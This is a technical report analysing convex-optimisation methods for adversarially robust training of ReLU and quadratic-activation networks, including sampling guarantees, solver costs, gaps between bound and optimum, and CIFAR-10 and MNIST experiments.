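A stronger fact follows from the robust constraints. Bai and colleagues do not state it, so the derivation here is not theirs. Suppose that ε is positive and that a nonzero vector v_i satisfies the constraints for pattern D_i. With e_ik equal to +1 where the pattern is on and −1 where it is off, the constraints are

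e_ik x_k·v_i ≥ ε‖v_i‖₁ for every training point k.

The right-hand side is positive, so x_k·v_i is strictly positive wherever the pattern is on and strictly negative wherever it is off. Thus v_i produces the pattern D_i on the unperturbed data. If no weight vector produces D_i on the unperturbed data, then v_i is zero, and the same argument applies to w_i. The result also holds with a bias left out of the l1 norm, since a neuron with only a bias is either on everywhere or off everywhere.

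The exact program therefore has the same optimal value with or without the additional patterns. Bai and colleagues expected these patterns to lengthen the list only slightly when ε is small, but the optimal value is the same however many there are. They proved a related result for ordinary training, where adding patterns that no weight vector can produce does not change the optimal value.

Many patterns of the original data are useless too. In the three-point example, the boxes are [0.4, 1.6], [1.4, 2.6] and [3.4, 4.6], and the first two overlap.

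| State at 1, 2 and 4 | Occurs on the original data | Allows a nonzero vector at ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | yes | yes |
| off, off, off | yes | yes |
| off, off, on | yes | yes |
| on, on, off | yes | yes |
| off, on, on | yes | no |
| on, off, off | yes | no |
| on, off, on | no | no |
| off, on, off | no | no |

A neuron can keep different states at 2 and 4 if its border lies between 2.6 and 3.4, but it must have the same state at 1 and 2 because their boxes both contain 1.5. This leaves four of the eight patterns, and one of those, "off, off, off", adds nothing to any training score.

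For data without a bias, a linear program can test a pattern in advance. It maximizes the smallest value of e_ik x_k·v over k, subject to ‖v‖₁ ≤ 1. The pattern is usable exactly when this maximum is at least ε, so raising ε can rule out patterns but never add any.

When the data have low rank, listing all the original patterns is realistic. The 40 points in two dimensions from the earlier count have at most 80 patterns. With two features and a bias, 34 points have at most 1,124 patterns, which gives up to 6,744 unknowns.

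### Sampling patterns

For larger problems, Bai and colleagues sample the patterns as follows.

1. Draw a random direction a, with each entry from a normal distribution.
2. Record the pattern that a produces on the original data.
3. Shift every feature of every training point by +ε or −ε at random, which moves each point to a random vertex of its box. Record the pattern that a produces on the shifted data, and repeat this several times with new shifts.
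4. Discard duplicates, and return to step 1 until the list has P_s different patterns.
5. Solve the robust program with this list and convert the solution into a network.

The zero-weight result suggests dropping step 3. A pattern from the shifted data helps only if some other direction also produces it on the original data. Otherwise, it takes up one of the P_s places while its vectors stay at zero. Those places would be better used by drawing more directions in step 1 and keeping only the patterns that pass the linear-program test.

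Sampling can raise the program's optimal value, but the value is still an upper bound on the min-max optimum.

### What the sampling theorem guarantees

Bai and colleagues also prove a theorem about the size of the sample, for training without an attacker. It has two constants between 0 and 1. The first, ξ, is the chance of drawing an unlucky sample. The second, ψ, limits the chance that one more random pattern would lower the optimal value if the sample was not unlucky. For n training points, the guarantee holds if

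P_s ≥ (n + 1)/(ψξ) − 1,

or if P_s meets a second condition, (2/ξ)(n + 1 − log ψ).

The required number of sampled patterns grows in proportion to n and does not depend on the rank of the data, whereas the total number of patterns grows exponentially with the rank. However, the guarantee can be weak. For n = 40 and P_s = 128, the first condition gives ψξ = 41/129, or 0.318. Setting ψ = ξ makes each about 0.56, so the theorem guarantees with a probability of only 44% that another pattern has at most a 56% chance of helping. Reducing both constants to 0.1 would take 4,099 draws under the first condition and 867 under the second.

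The second condition seems to have its constants swapped. As printed, with n = 40 and ξ = 0.5, it requires only 247 draws to guarantee that ψ is at most one in a billion, which is too few to rule out events that rare. Swapping ψ and ξ gives the usual form of such results and leaves the figure of 867 unchanged.

More importantly, the theorem bounds the probability that another pattern would lower the loss but not the size of the reduction, so a rarely drawn pattern could still lower it a great deal. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not directly bounded the distance to the optimum, but argue that applying the theorem repeatedly shows it to be small. However, the guarantee weakens quickly with repetition. If each new pattern has a 10% chance of lowering the loss, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the next ten will. Kim and Pilanci's approximation theorem does bound the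 distance, but only for ordinary training and under strong assumptions about the data.

The figure of 128 comes from an experiment with 40 random points in two dimensions. Bai and colleagues trained networks without an attacker, doubling the number of patterns from 4 to 2,048 and running each size 15 times. From 128 patterns onwards the final loss was consistently low, and adding more hardly reduced it. They compared 128 with their upper bound of 11,239 patterns and concluded that a small sample is enough. But without a bias there are at most 80 patterns, and 128 is the first size they tested above 80, so the loss may have levelled off because every possible pattern was already included. With a bias the maximum would be 1,562, and 128 would be only a sample of them. The largest runs used 2,048 patterns, more than either maximum, so they must have included patterns that the original data cannot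 produce.

The theorem does not cover the image experiments, because it requires at least as many patterns as training points. The robust experiment used 36 patterns for 600 images, and an experiment without an attacker used 24 patterns for 11,809 MNIST images.

Bai and colleagues state that the theorem extends to the robust program but give no separate proof. Adapting it directly seems to require nd + 1 in place of n + 1, because the worst loss at each point depends on all d entries of the slope θ_k, while the ordinary loss depends on only one score. For 600 images with 147 features, that would raise the minimum from about 600 patterns to about 88,000.

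For ordinary training, Bai and colleagues describe a more informative, direct test. It applies to a simplified version of the program in which the neurons' input weights are random and fixed. After training, they draw new weight vectors u of length 1 and count how many violate the optimality condition |z·max(0, Xu)| ≤ β, where z is the list of errors under the squared loss. Adding a neuron that violates the condition would lower the loss. If none of 1,000 new neurons violates it, the chance that the next one does is at most 3.9%, with 95% confidence. The paper's printed formula gives 0.15% because it omits a square root.

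### Interior-point solvers

Bai and colleagues solved the robust program on a laptop with general-purpose software, mainly the commercial solver MOSEK. MOSEK uses an interior-point method, which moves through the inside of the permitted region towards the optimum. It reaches high precision in few steps, but it must solve a new system of linear equations at every step, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of unknowns.

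The robust experiment with 600 images had 10,584 unknowns and 43,200 constraints, which is manageable. Full-size MNIST images have 784 features, so even 24 patterns give 37,632 unknowns.

In the 2021 version of the work, Bai and colleagues report running times on a small medical data set with 581 training points, five features and 120 patterns. The robust program took 38.3 seconds on average and the convex program without an attacker took 36.9, so the robust constraints added about 4%. Adversarial training with PGD took 143 seconds and ordinary gradient training took 5. The robust program was therefore faster than PGD training here, but the data had only five features, and interior-point methods are best suited to such problems.

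### The alternating direction method

To solve larger problems, Bai and colleagues developed a solver based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It uses separate copies of the unknowns for the loss, the penalty and the constraints. Each iteration has three steps.

1. Adjust the first copy to reduce the loss while staying close to the other copies. With the squared loss, this means solving a system of linear equations.
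2. Shorten each vector in the second copy, setting it to zero if it is short enough, and replace every negative entry in the third copy with zero.
3. Update a running record of how far the copies disagree, which pushes them closer together in the next iteration.

The matrix in step 1 is the same in every iteration, so the solver factorises it only once. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of unknowns for the factorisation, and with the square for each reuse of the factors. For other losses, step 1 has no closed form, so the solver takes gradient steps on one pattern's vectors at a time.

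Bai and colleagues prove that the error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration, given a small enough step size and a smooth, strictly convex loss. They put the cost of an iteration at order n²d² if the number of patterns grows in proportion to n, which is far from practical for large n. With as many patterns as training points, the 11,809 MNIST images would require a matrix with 18.5 million rows, which would take up about 2.7 petabytes. The experiments were feasible because they used 24 patterns.

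The MNIST task was to tell 2s from 8s without an attacker. The times are averages over five runs.

| Loss | Method | Time (seconds) | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Interior-point | 14,879 | 1.146 | 70.99% |
| Squared | ADMM, 10 iterations | 802 | 223.2 | 98.90% |
| Squared | Back-propagation | 74 | 422.4 | 98.86% |
| Cross-entropy | Interior-point | 14,217 | 1.007 | 98.21% |
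| Cross-entropy | ADMM, 34 iterations | 556 | 310.3 | 98.89% |
| Cross-entropy | Back-propagation | 62 | 437.6 | 98.91% |

Back-propagation here means ordinary gradient training of the nonconvex problem. With the squared loss, ADMM was about 19 times as fast as the interior-point method, but it stopped at a training loss nearly 200 times higher, so this ratio does not measure how much faster it reaches the optimum. Further iterations would have added fairly little time, since each took about 35 seconds, or 4.4% of the total. Building and factorising the matrix took more than half the time.

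Stopping early did not reduce accuracy on new images. Bai and colleagues attribute the interior-point method's 70.99% to overfitting, which is plausible with three times as many unknowns as training images. A user who wants only an accurate classifier may have little reason to reach the optimum, though there is more reason to do so when the goal is a low upper bound on the min-max problem.

ADMM's running time depends heavily on the number of features. When classifying pullovers and bags from Fashion MNIST, ADMM took 423.5 seconds with 784 features and 11.5 seconds with 196. Back-propagation took 74 and 25 seconds respectively, so ADMM was faster only on the smaller images.

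Bai and colleagues report ADMM results only for training without an attacker. The solver would need changes to handle the robust program, because replacing negative entries with zero enforces the ordinary constraints but not the robust ones, which also involve ε‖v_i‖₁. The convergence proof would also need work, because the worst-case loss contains ‖θ_k‖₁, which is not smooth. Neither obstacle looks fundamental, but the 802 seconds is not evidence about the cost of robust training.

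### The penalty method

Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, replace the robust constraints with a penalty in the objective when the vectors violate them. Standard deep-learning software can then minimise this objective by gradient descent on a graphics processor, without building a large matrix. Gradient descent starts with every vector at zero, which satisfies all the constraints.

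This let Kuelbs and colleagues use 500 patterns and all of CIFAR-10. Their network replaces the last two layers of a larger image classifier, so the perturbations apply to the features that the earlier layers compute, not to pixels. They also limited the perturbations with the l1 norm instead of a box. They claim that their method needs less computation than PGD training, but the main text has no running times to support this.

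A penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out. Where a violation remains, a neuron may switch on or off within a perturbation box, and the program's loss may then be lower than the network's true worst-case loss. Kuelbs and colleagues describe the violations in their runs as negligible but give no figures.

Their penalty can also miss violations entirely. For each pattern and training point, it adds the constraints for v_i and w_i together, so slack in one can hide a violation in the other. Suppose that x_k = 2, the pattern is on, and the radius is 0.5. With v_i = 2 and w_i = −0.5, the two constraints are

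4 ≥ 1 and −1 ≥ 0.25.

The second constraint is false, but the sum of the two, 3 ≥ 1.25, is true, so the penalty is zero. The program computes a score of 4 − (−1) = 5, but in the real network the second neuron is off at x_k, so the score is 4. For a point labelled +1, the program would overstate the margin. Penalising the two constraints separately would fix this with almost no extra computation.

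### Checking a solution

**Constraint violation.** The largest radius at which the solution satisfies all the constraints is the smallest value of e_ik x_k·v_i/‖v_i‖₁ over all nonzero vectors v_i and training points x_k, with any bias left out of the norm. If training used ε = 0.1 and the smallest value is 0.098, the closed-form worst loss is exact for boxes of radius 0.098, but not necessarily for 0.1. Solving with a slightly larger ε than needed leaves room for such errors. If a vector has a negative value at some training point, its neuron is in the wrong state there even without a perturbation. Setting that vector to zero satisfies its constraints, but the objective must then be recomputed.

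When Bai and colleagues solve the convex problem with ADMM, they compare its objective with the training loss of the recovered network. A large gap indicates serious constraint violations, in which case they recommend increasing the parameter that makes the copies agree. A small gap is weaker evidence that the constraints hold, because errors at different points can cancel in the average.

The upper bound applies to networks with at least as many neurons as the solution has nonzero vectors. Numerical solvers often return tiny values instead of zeros, so a user should remove the negligible vectors, count the rest and recompute the objective. If no vectors remain, the network gives every input a score of zero and the hinge loss is 1. The radius may then be too large for the data, or none of the sampled patterns may be useful. If the full list of patterns is short, testing it with the linear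 program can show which explanation is right.

One check compares the program's value with the network's loss under attack. It converts the solution into a network and evaluates it at the vertex −ε · y_k · sign(θ_k) for each training point, using the hinge loss or cross-entropy. The average loss plus the weight penalty should equal the program's value up to rounding. A larger difference in either direction means a constraint fails or the code has an error. PGD is a useful second check because it does not rely on the formula for θ_k. If PGD finds a higher loss than the program's, the program's value is not a valid bound for that network.

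## How far above the true optimum can the bound lie?

With the hinge loss, setting every weight to zero gives an objective of 1, so neither the robust convex program's optimum nor the min-max optimum can exceed 1. The gap between them is always less than 1, but it can be arbitrarily close to 1, even with four training points in two dimensions. For a fixed data set, the gap almost always shrinks to zero as ε goes to zero.

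### Borders that must miss every box

The gap comes from the robust constraints, which keep every neuron's border out of the interior of every training point's box. In the min-max problem, a border may cut through a box, and this raises the objective only if some perturbation in the box then causes a higher loss.

Overlapping boxes make the restriction severe, because no border can pass between them. If the two points have the same label, the overlap doesn't increase the loss in the min-max problem, but the restriction still excludes every neuron that would separate them. If the labels differ, the overlap forces a loss on every network. At an input in both boxes where the network's score is s, the hinge losses for the two labels are at least 1 − s and 1 + s, so the two worst-case losses add up to at least 2.

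Bai and colleagues observed the effect on 15 random points in one dimension, with random labels and ε = 0.03. Their method ignored a positive point whose box conflicted with its neighbours' and gave the whole neighbourhood one class. This happens because the constraints stop any neuron from switching over a run of overlapping boxes, so the score there is linear and changes sign at most once. Ignoring a lone point is often the best choice in the min-max problem too, so this behaviour alone does not prove a gap.

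### The two-point example at ε = 1.2

The earlier example had x_1 = 2 labelled +1, x_2 = −1 labelled −1, the hinge loss, β = 0.1 and no bias. The bound was exact at ε = 0.5. At ε = 1.2 the boxes are [0.8, 3.2] and [−2.2, 0.2], and the second contains 0, where every neuron without a bias has its border.

A neuron with a positive weight v should be on at x_1 and off at x_2. The robust constraints are

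2v ≥ 1.2|v| and v ≥ 1.2|v|.

The second holds only for v = 0. A negative weight has to satisfy −v ≥ 1.2|v| at x_2, which also requires v = 0. The program therefore has only one solution, with every vector equal to zero, and its optimal value is 1.

The min-max problem allows a better network. Let f(x) = a max(0, x) with a ≥ 0. The worst input for the first point is 0.8, with a loss of max(0, 1 − 0.8a). The worst input for the second is 0.2, with a loss of 1 + 0.2a. A neuron for negative inputs cannot help, because the second box contains 0, where the score is always 0 and the loss is 1. The objective is

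½ max(0, 1 − 0.8a) + ½(1 + 0.2a) + 0.1a.

Raising a by one unit lowers the first term by 0.4 and raises the other two by 0.1 each, so the sum is smallest when the first term reaches zero, at a = 1.25. The sum is then 0 + 0.625 + 0.125 = 0.75. This network protects the first point completely but misclassifies the second for inputs between 0 and 0.2. The robust constraints rule out this tradeoff, and the gap is 0.25.

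| ε | Min-max optimum | Program's optimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.606 | 1 | 0.394 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The min-max optimum rises smoothly with ε, but the program's optimum jumps from 0.6 to 1 as soon as the second box extends past zero. From ε = 1.4 onwards, the zero network is also optimal for the min-max problem, so the gap disappears again.

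### One small training point can force every weight to zero

The example is a special case of a result we derive here. If the network has no bias and one training point has all its coordinates smaller than ε in absolute value, the robust program's only solution is the zero network.

Let x be that point and v any vector in the program. Then |x·v| is at most the largest absolute coordinate of x times ‖v‖₁. Since that coordinate is less than ε, |x·v| is less than ε‖v‖₁ whenever v is nonzero, and the robust constraint at x fails whether the neuron should be on or off. Geometrically, the origin is in the interior of the point's box, and without a bias every border passes through the origin, so every border cuts the box.

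One such point can make the bound very loose, even for a large data set. Suppose that ε = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that 99 training points lie at 2 with label +1 or at −2 with label −1, and that one lies at 0.1 with label +1. The program's optimum is 1. The network f(x) = ⅔x, which needs two neurons, has a worst-case margin of 1 at each of the 99 points. Its worst-case loss at the last point is 1.27, which adds 0.013 to the average, and its weight penalty is 0.133. The min-max optimum is therefore at most 0.146.

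The condition becomes rare as the number of features grows. If the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ε = 0.1, about 8% of points meet it with one feature, but only about one in 300,000 with five. Adding a bias removes the problem, as long as the attacker cannot change the bias. Bai and colleagues add it as a column of ones, and under a literal reading of their perturbation set, the attacker can change that column too. Under that reading, if ε is greater than 1, a point with small coordinates forces the zero network even with a bias.

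### When only a linear classifier is left

With a bias that the attacker cannot change, the program can lose its nonlinear neurons but never its linear classifiers. This fact is also derived here. Suppose that no hyperplane passes between the boxes, meaning that every hyperplane that misses their interiors has all of them on one side. Each neuron that satisfies the robust constraints is then either on at every training point or off at every training point. Neurons that are always off add nothing. The rest add up to the same linear score θ·x + c in every box, so the program reduces to minimising

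(1/n) Σ_k max(0, 1 − y_k(θ·x_k + c) + ε‖θ‖₁) + β·R(θ, c).

This is the robust loss of a linear classifier plus a penalty. R(θ, c) is the smallest total length of always-on vectors that produce θ and c.

Every linear classifier remains available as long as the list of patterns includes the one that is on everywhere. Two neurons are enough, because

max(0, t + ½(θ·x + c)) − max(0, t − ½(θ·x + c)) = θ·x + c

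whenever both neurons are on. They stay on throughout all the boxes if t is at least ½(|θ·x_k + c| + ε‖θ‖₁) for every training point. The program's optimum is therefore never above the robust loss of the best linear classifier plus the penalty for building it. That penalty includes the bias weights, so it may matter when the features have large values. Random sampling is unlikely to draw the always-on pattern for centred data with many features, and adding it by hand costs only two vectors.

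A linear classifier can be much worse than the best network. Consider four points with alternating labels:

| Point | Label | First feature at ε = 0.9 | Second feature at ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, −1) | +1 | 0.1 to 1.9 | −1.9 to −0.1 |
| B = (2, 1) | −1 | 1.1 to 2.9 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| C = (0, 2) | +1 | −0.9 to 0.9 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| D = (−1, 0) | −1 | −1.9 to −0.1 | −0.9 to 0.9 |

The boxes surround a small hole like the blades of a pinwheel and do not touch, but no line passes between them. A line that separates A from B must run above A and below B.

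1. If it also runs above D, it passes on or above the corners (−0.1, 0.9) of D and (1.9, −0.1) of A. At a first coordinate of 1.1 its height is then at least 0.3, so it cannot run below B, which starts at 0.1.
2. If it runs below D, it must climb from −0.9 or lower at −0.1 to −0.1 or higher at 0.1. Its slope is then at least 4, so at 1.1 its height is at least 3.9, and it runs above the whole of B.

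A quarter turn around (0.5, 0.5) moves each box onto the next one, so the same argument applies to B and C, C and D, and D and A. Any division of the boxes into two groups separates at least one of these pairs.

Only linear scores remain. A and C have the same midpoint as B and D, so a linear score has the same average on both pairs. If that average is s, the mean hinge loss is at least ½(1 − s) + ½(1 + s) = 1. The program's optimum is therefore 1 for every positive β. But the boxes are disjoint, so a wide enough network can have a margin of at least 1 throughout all four and a robust loss of zero. Its objective is then β times a fixed number, so as β tends to zero, the objective also tends to zero and the gap tends to 1.

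### What happens as ε approaches zero

In the proof of their robust constraints, Bai and colleagues remark that the worst perturbations shrink to zero with ε and conclude that the gap diminishes, but they give no rate. Their argument is also incomplete because it doesn't account for the networks that the constraints exclude. If a network has no bias and one training point's features are all zero, the program's only solution at every positive ε is the zero network, so the gap need not close as ε shrinks.

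Apart from that case, the conclusion is right, and the gap is at most a constant times ε for small ε. This report's proof assumes a complete list of patterns. Let p₀ be the optimal value of ordinary training. The min-max optimum is at least p₀, because the worst loss in a box is never below the loss at its centre. We therefore only need to find a solution of the robust program whose value is close to p₀.

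1. Take an optimal solution of ordinary training and let v be one of its nonzero vectors. If its border runs exactly through a training point, the neuron outputs zero there whether the pattern counts it as on or off. We can therefore choose a pattern for v that some vector s satisfies with room to spare, so that e_k x_k·s ≥ 1 for every training point k. Here e_k is +1 if the neuron should be on at x_k and −1 if it should be off.
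2. Replace v with v + τs, where τ = 2ε‖v‖₁. The left side of each robust constraint is now at least τ. The right side is at most ε‖v‖₁ + ετ‖s‖₁, which is no more than τ if ε ≤ 1/(2‖s‖₁).
3. Each vector has moved by a multiple of ε, so the loss and the penalty have risen by at most a multiple of ε.

The constant can be large. If two training points lie close together on opposite sides of a boundary, s has to be long, and the guarantee covers only very small radii.

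The inequality with p₀ also places the min-max optimum on a given data set between the convex program's optimum at ε = 0 and its optimum at the chosen ε. This range may be too wide to be useful. On the small medical data set, Bai and colleagues obtained 0.24 and 0.97 with 120 sampled patterns, and the true lower end may be below 0.24 because sampling can only raise these values.

### Loosening the robust constraints

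For losses that never increase as the margin grows, such as the hinge loss and cross-entropy, the robust constraints are stricter than an upper bound requires. We also derive the following relaxation.

A neuron built from v_i raises the margin at points labelled +1 and lowers it at points labelled −1. A neuron built from w_i does the reverse. Let z be the neuron's input after a perturbation, and let d_ik be 1 if its pattern has it on at point k and 0 otherwise. The amount by which v_i violates its constraint at point k is

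q_ik = max(0, ε‖v_i‖₁ − (2d_ik − 1)x_k·v_i),

and the same formula with w_i applies to the other vectors.

Where the neuron raises the margin, a violation does no harm. Its true output max(0, z) is never below d_ik·z, the output that the program assumes, so the program can only understate the margin. Where the neuron lowers the margin, its true output exceeds d_ik·z by at most q_ik. The worst hinge loss at point k is therefore at most

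max(0, 1 − y_k x_k·θ_k + ε‖θ_k‖₁ + Q_k),

where θ_k is the slope from the robust program and Q_k is the sum of q_ik over the neurons that lower the margin at that point. This expression is convex in the unknowns. Minimising its average plus the usual weight penalty, with no constraints at all, gives an upper bound on the min-max optimum that is never above the original one, because Q_k is zero whenever the original constraints hold.

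In the two-point example at ε = 1.2, a neuron with slope a violates its constraint at x_2 by 1.2a − a = 0.2a. Adding this to the loss gives exactly the min-max objective, so the relaxed bound is 0.75 and the gap disappears. In the example with 100 points, the relaxed bound is at most 0.149, while the original program's is 1. But these examples have few neurons. The bound may be loose when many neurons can switch inside the same box, because Q_k adds up each neuron's worst violation separately, as interval arithmetic does.

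The penalty method of Kuelbs and colleagues is close to this relaxation. Their objective would be a valid upper bound for the hinge loss if the method penalised v_i and w_i separately, weighted each violation by at least 1/n and kept the robust program's weight penalty. A weight of 1/n is enough because a violation of q raises the average hinge loss by at most q/n.

### An exact convex program for quadratic activations

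The gap disappears for a different kind of network and attacker. Kuelbs and colleagues replace the ReLU with a least-squares quadratic approximation, σ(t) = 0.09t² + 0.5t + 0.47. Their attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most r, so the set of perturbed inputs is an l2 ball instead of a box. They fix the length of every u_j at 1 and use the penalty β Σ_j |α_j|.

A quadratic neuron has no on and off states, so there are no activation patterns to list and no borders to keep out of the boxes. The whole score is a quadratic function of the input, and its coefficients can serve as the unknowns. Each neuron with a positive α_j contributes α_j(u_j, 1)(u_j, 1)ᵀ to a matrix Z, and each neuron with a negative α_j contributes |α_j|(u_j, 1)(u_j, 1)ᵀ to a matrix Z′. Both matrices have d + 1 rows and are positive semidefinite. Let S = Z − Z′, with S₁ for its upper left block of d rows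 and d columns, S₂ for the first d entries of its last column and S₄ for its corner entry. Z and Z′ have blocks with the same names. Writing a, b and c for the three coefficients of σ, the score is

f(x) = a x·(S₁x) + b S₂·x + c S₄,

which is linear in Z and Z′. The margin at x_k + δ is then

δ·(Q_k δ) + g_k·δ + h_k,

with Q_k = y_k a S₁, g_k = y_k(b S₂ + 2a S₁x_k) and h_k = y_k f(x_k). The convex program is to minimise

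(1/n) Σ_k max(0, 1 − m_k) + β(Z₄ + Z′₄)

over Z, Z′ and two numbers m_k and λ_k ≥ 0 for each training point, subject to two sets of conditions.

- Z and Z′ are positive semidefinite, the diagonal entries of Z₁ add up to Z₄, and those of Z′₁ add up to Z′₄. This reflects the fixed length of the u_j.
- For each k, the matrix with λ_k I + Q_k in the upper left block, ½g_k in the last column and last row, and h_k − λ_k r² − m_k in the corner is positive semidefinite.

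The second condition makes m_k a lower bound on the margin throughout the ball, because it is equivalent to

δ·(Q_k δ) + g_k·δ + h_k − m_k ≥ λ_k(r² − ‖δ‖²) for every δ.

Inside the ball the right side is at least zero, so the margin is at least m_k. Conversely, by a theorem called the S-procedure, if the margin is at least m_k everywhere in the ball, then some λ_k ≥ 0 satisfies the condition, even when the quadratic is not convex. So the largest possible m_k equals the worst margin. At one point in their proof, Kuelbs and colleagues print this matrix with m_k added instead of subtracted, but their later formulas have the right sign.

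For example, let the margin be 3 + δ₁ − δ₂² and r = 1. The true minimum is 1.75, at δ₁ = −½ and δ₂² = ¾. The matrix condition requires λ ≥ 1 and m ≤ 3 − λ − 1/(4λ). The largest possible m is 1.75, at λ = 1, which is equal to the true minimum.

Kuelbs and colleagues prove that the program and the original training problem have the same optimal value if the number of neurons is at least the sum of the ranks of the optimal Z and Z′, which is at most 2(d + 1). One direction follows from the construction above, which turns every network into matrices with the same objective value. The other uses a procedure by Bartan and Pilanci that splits any permitted Z into terms of the form α(u, 1)(u, 1)ᵀ with u of length 1, and each term becomes a neuron. With 30 features and 500 training points, the program has 1,992 unknowns. Solving it still takes a lot of computation, and Kuelbs and colleagues computed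 exact solutions only for small data sets.

### Why the same method is not exact for a box

A single quadratic inequality, ‖δ‖² ≤ r², defines a ball, but a box needs one for each feature, δ_i² ≤ ε². Giving each inequality its own multiplier λ_i still yields a valid lower bound on the margin, but with more than one inequality, even the best such bound may not be exact. For the triangle in the earlier Max-Cut example, the largest value over the box is 2, while the best bound with three multipliers is 2.25. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can be exact for every quadratic over a box, because it would solve Max-Cut.

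A ball of radius ε√d contains the box, so training with r = ε√d gives an upper bound on the box problem for quadratic networks. For 784 pixels, that radius is 28ε, so the attacker could change a single pixel by 28ε. This reintroduces a gap between the bound and the true optimum, now because the attacker is too strong rather than because the network is restricted.

An exact program can also return a trivial classifier. On a breast cancer data set with β = 0.01, Kuelbs and colleagues found that radii above about 2.3 led to networks that predicted only one class. They attribute this to intersecting balls around points of different classes. Their program has no gap, so the trivial classifier results from the min-max problem itself. The robust ReLU program, however, can return a trivial classifier even when much better networks exist, as it does on the pinwheel.

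The bound is exact for quadratic activations, but these can represent only a smaller class of functions. No quadratic score classifies all four pinwheel boxes correctly at ε = 0.9. If one did, adding its four rotated copies with alternating signs would give another that also does, with no constant or linear terms around (0.5, 0.5). Such a score has the same sign all along any ray from that centre. But the ray through A's corner (1.9, −0.1) also passes through the edge of B, where the score must have the opposite sign.

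## Do networks trained this way resist attacks?

In small experiments, networks trained with the robust convex program resist gradient attacks about as well as PGD-trained networks or better, and far better than networks trained without an attacker. The clearest advantage appears in an experiment with 600 very small images, where gradient training was probably poorly tuned. Results on a full-size image classifier look stronger, seemingly because the attack used to test it was weak.

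### Decision boundaries in two dimensions

Bai and colleagues also plotted the decision boundary, the line where the predicted class changes, for their 34 random points in the plane, again with ε = 0.08. At β = 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, the robust convex program's boundary did not cross any perturbation box. PGD training separated most of the boxes, but its boundary cut through one near (1, −1) at all three values of β. Training without an attacker separated the points but not their boxes.

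The worst-case loss pushes the decision boundary out of the boxes. The robust constraints alone do not do this, because they keep each neuron's border out of the boxes but still let the score change sign where no neuron switches. At β = 0.01, the weight penalty outweighed the effect of the worst-case loss, and the boundary looked much like those from ordinary training.

### Birds and ships

The main test used the 600 reduced CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships. Their 147 features correspond to 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. The convex programs' 36 patterns gave at most 72 neurons, and Bai and colleagues used 72 neurons in the networks trained by gradient descent. The weight penalty was β = 10⁻⁴.

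The radius was ε = 10, which must be on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, so each value could change by up to about 4% of the full range. On a scale of 0 to 1, the box around each image would contain every image, and no classifier could exceed 50% accuracy under the worst perturbations.

Bai and colleagues attacked the networks with FGSM and with PGD, which took 40 steps of size ε/30 from the unaltered image. The hinge loss is flat once the margin exceeds 1, so they gave the flat part a tiny slope to provide the attacks with a nonzero gradient. Their printed PGD formula always takes the gradient at the unaltered image, which would make PGD identical to FGSM. But the two attacks gave different accuracies, so the code presumably recomputed the gradient at each step.

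The table gives averages over seven runs for the first five methods. The last two rows come from Bai and colleagues' comparison with the linear relaxation of Wong and Kolter and the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no attacker | 79.56% | 47.09% | 45.60% | 0.315 |
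| Gradient descent with FGSM | 75.30% | 61.03% | 60.99% | 0.837 |
| Gradient descent with PGD | 76.56% | 62.48% | 62.44% | 0.822 |
| Convex program, no attacker | 81.01% | 0.49% | 0.36% | 0.007 |
| Robust convex program | 78.36% | 66.95% | 66.81% | 0.651 |
| Linear relaxation | 74.05% | not given | 58.65% | not given |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 73.35% | not given | 40.45% | not given |

The robust program beat PGD training by 4.4 points under attack and 1.8 points on unaltered images. The averages are consistent with a test set of 2,000 images, the number of birds and ships in CIFAR-10's test set, so the lead under attack is about 87 images. That lead is too large to be explained by the choice of test images, though the choice of the 600 training images could matter more. The same results appear in all three versions of the work, so they count as one experiment.

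A classifier that gave every image the same label would score 50% under any attack. The robust program scored 17 points higher. The semidefinite method and gradient descent without an attacker both scored below 50%.

The convex program without an attacker had the highest clean accuracy but classified only about seven of the 2,000 images correctly under PGD. Its training objective of 0.007 means it fitted the training images almost perfectly, but its score evidently changes steeply around new images. Finding the global optimum of the ordinary training problem therefore gives no protection by itself. The robust program resists PGD better because of its worst-case loss and robust constraints.

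FGSM and PGD gave almost the same accuracy on the robust network. FGSM finds the worst perturbation when the score is linear over the box of allowed inputs, so the agreement suggests that few neurons switch on or off near the test images in ways that help the attacker. The true worst-case accuracy may therefore be close to 66.81%. An exact verifier could probably check this, because current programs can verify aircraft-control networks with 300 neurons.

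Bai and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the relaxations can be extremely loose and unstable. The semidefinite method did fail when they raised its robustness setting above 0.04. But accuracy under PGD does not measure how loose a bound is, and training for provable robustness often sacrifices some accuracy under attack. Both methods also date from 2018, before the combinations of interval bounds and attacks that now give the best results in certified training.

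### What the training objectives show

If the robust program's solution satisfies the robust constraints, its objective of 0.651 is the exact min-max objective of the network it produces, so the best 72-neuron network has an objective of at most that value. PGD training ended at 0.822, which Bai and colleagues take as evidence that it failed to find an optimal network.

Whether that comparison is valid depends on how 0.822 was computed. If it is the loss on PGD-altered images plus the weight penalty, it is a lower bound on the PGD-trained network's true objective, since stronger perturbations could only raise the loss. It is also a lower bound if it was computed on unaltered images or without the penalty. In each case, the network's true objective exceeds the robust program's by at least 0.171. The conclusion would be uncertain only if 0.822 were something like a running average, which would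 include losses from earlier, worse weights.

PGD training therefore probably stopped well short of the optimum, but nonconvexity may not be the main reason. Even without an attacker, gradient descent stopped at 0.315, while solving the convex program shows that 72 neurons can reach 0.007. Gradient descent can usually fit 600 images almost perfectly with more than 10,000 weights, so these runs were probably too short or poorly tuned. The 4.4-point lead is therefore over a weak baseline. Better tuning would lower the PGD-trained network's training objective, but its accuracy on new images could go up or down.

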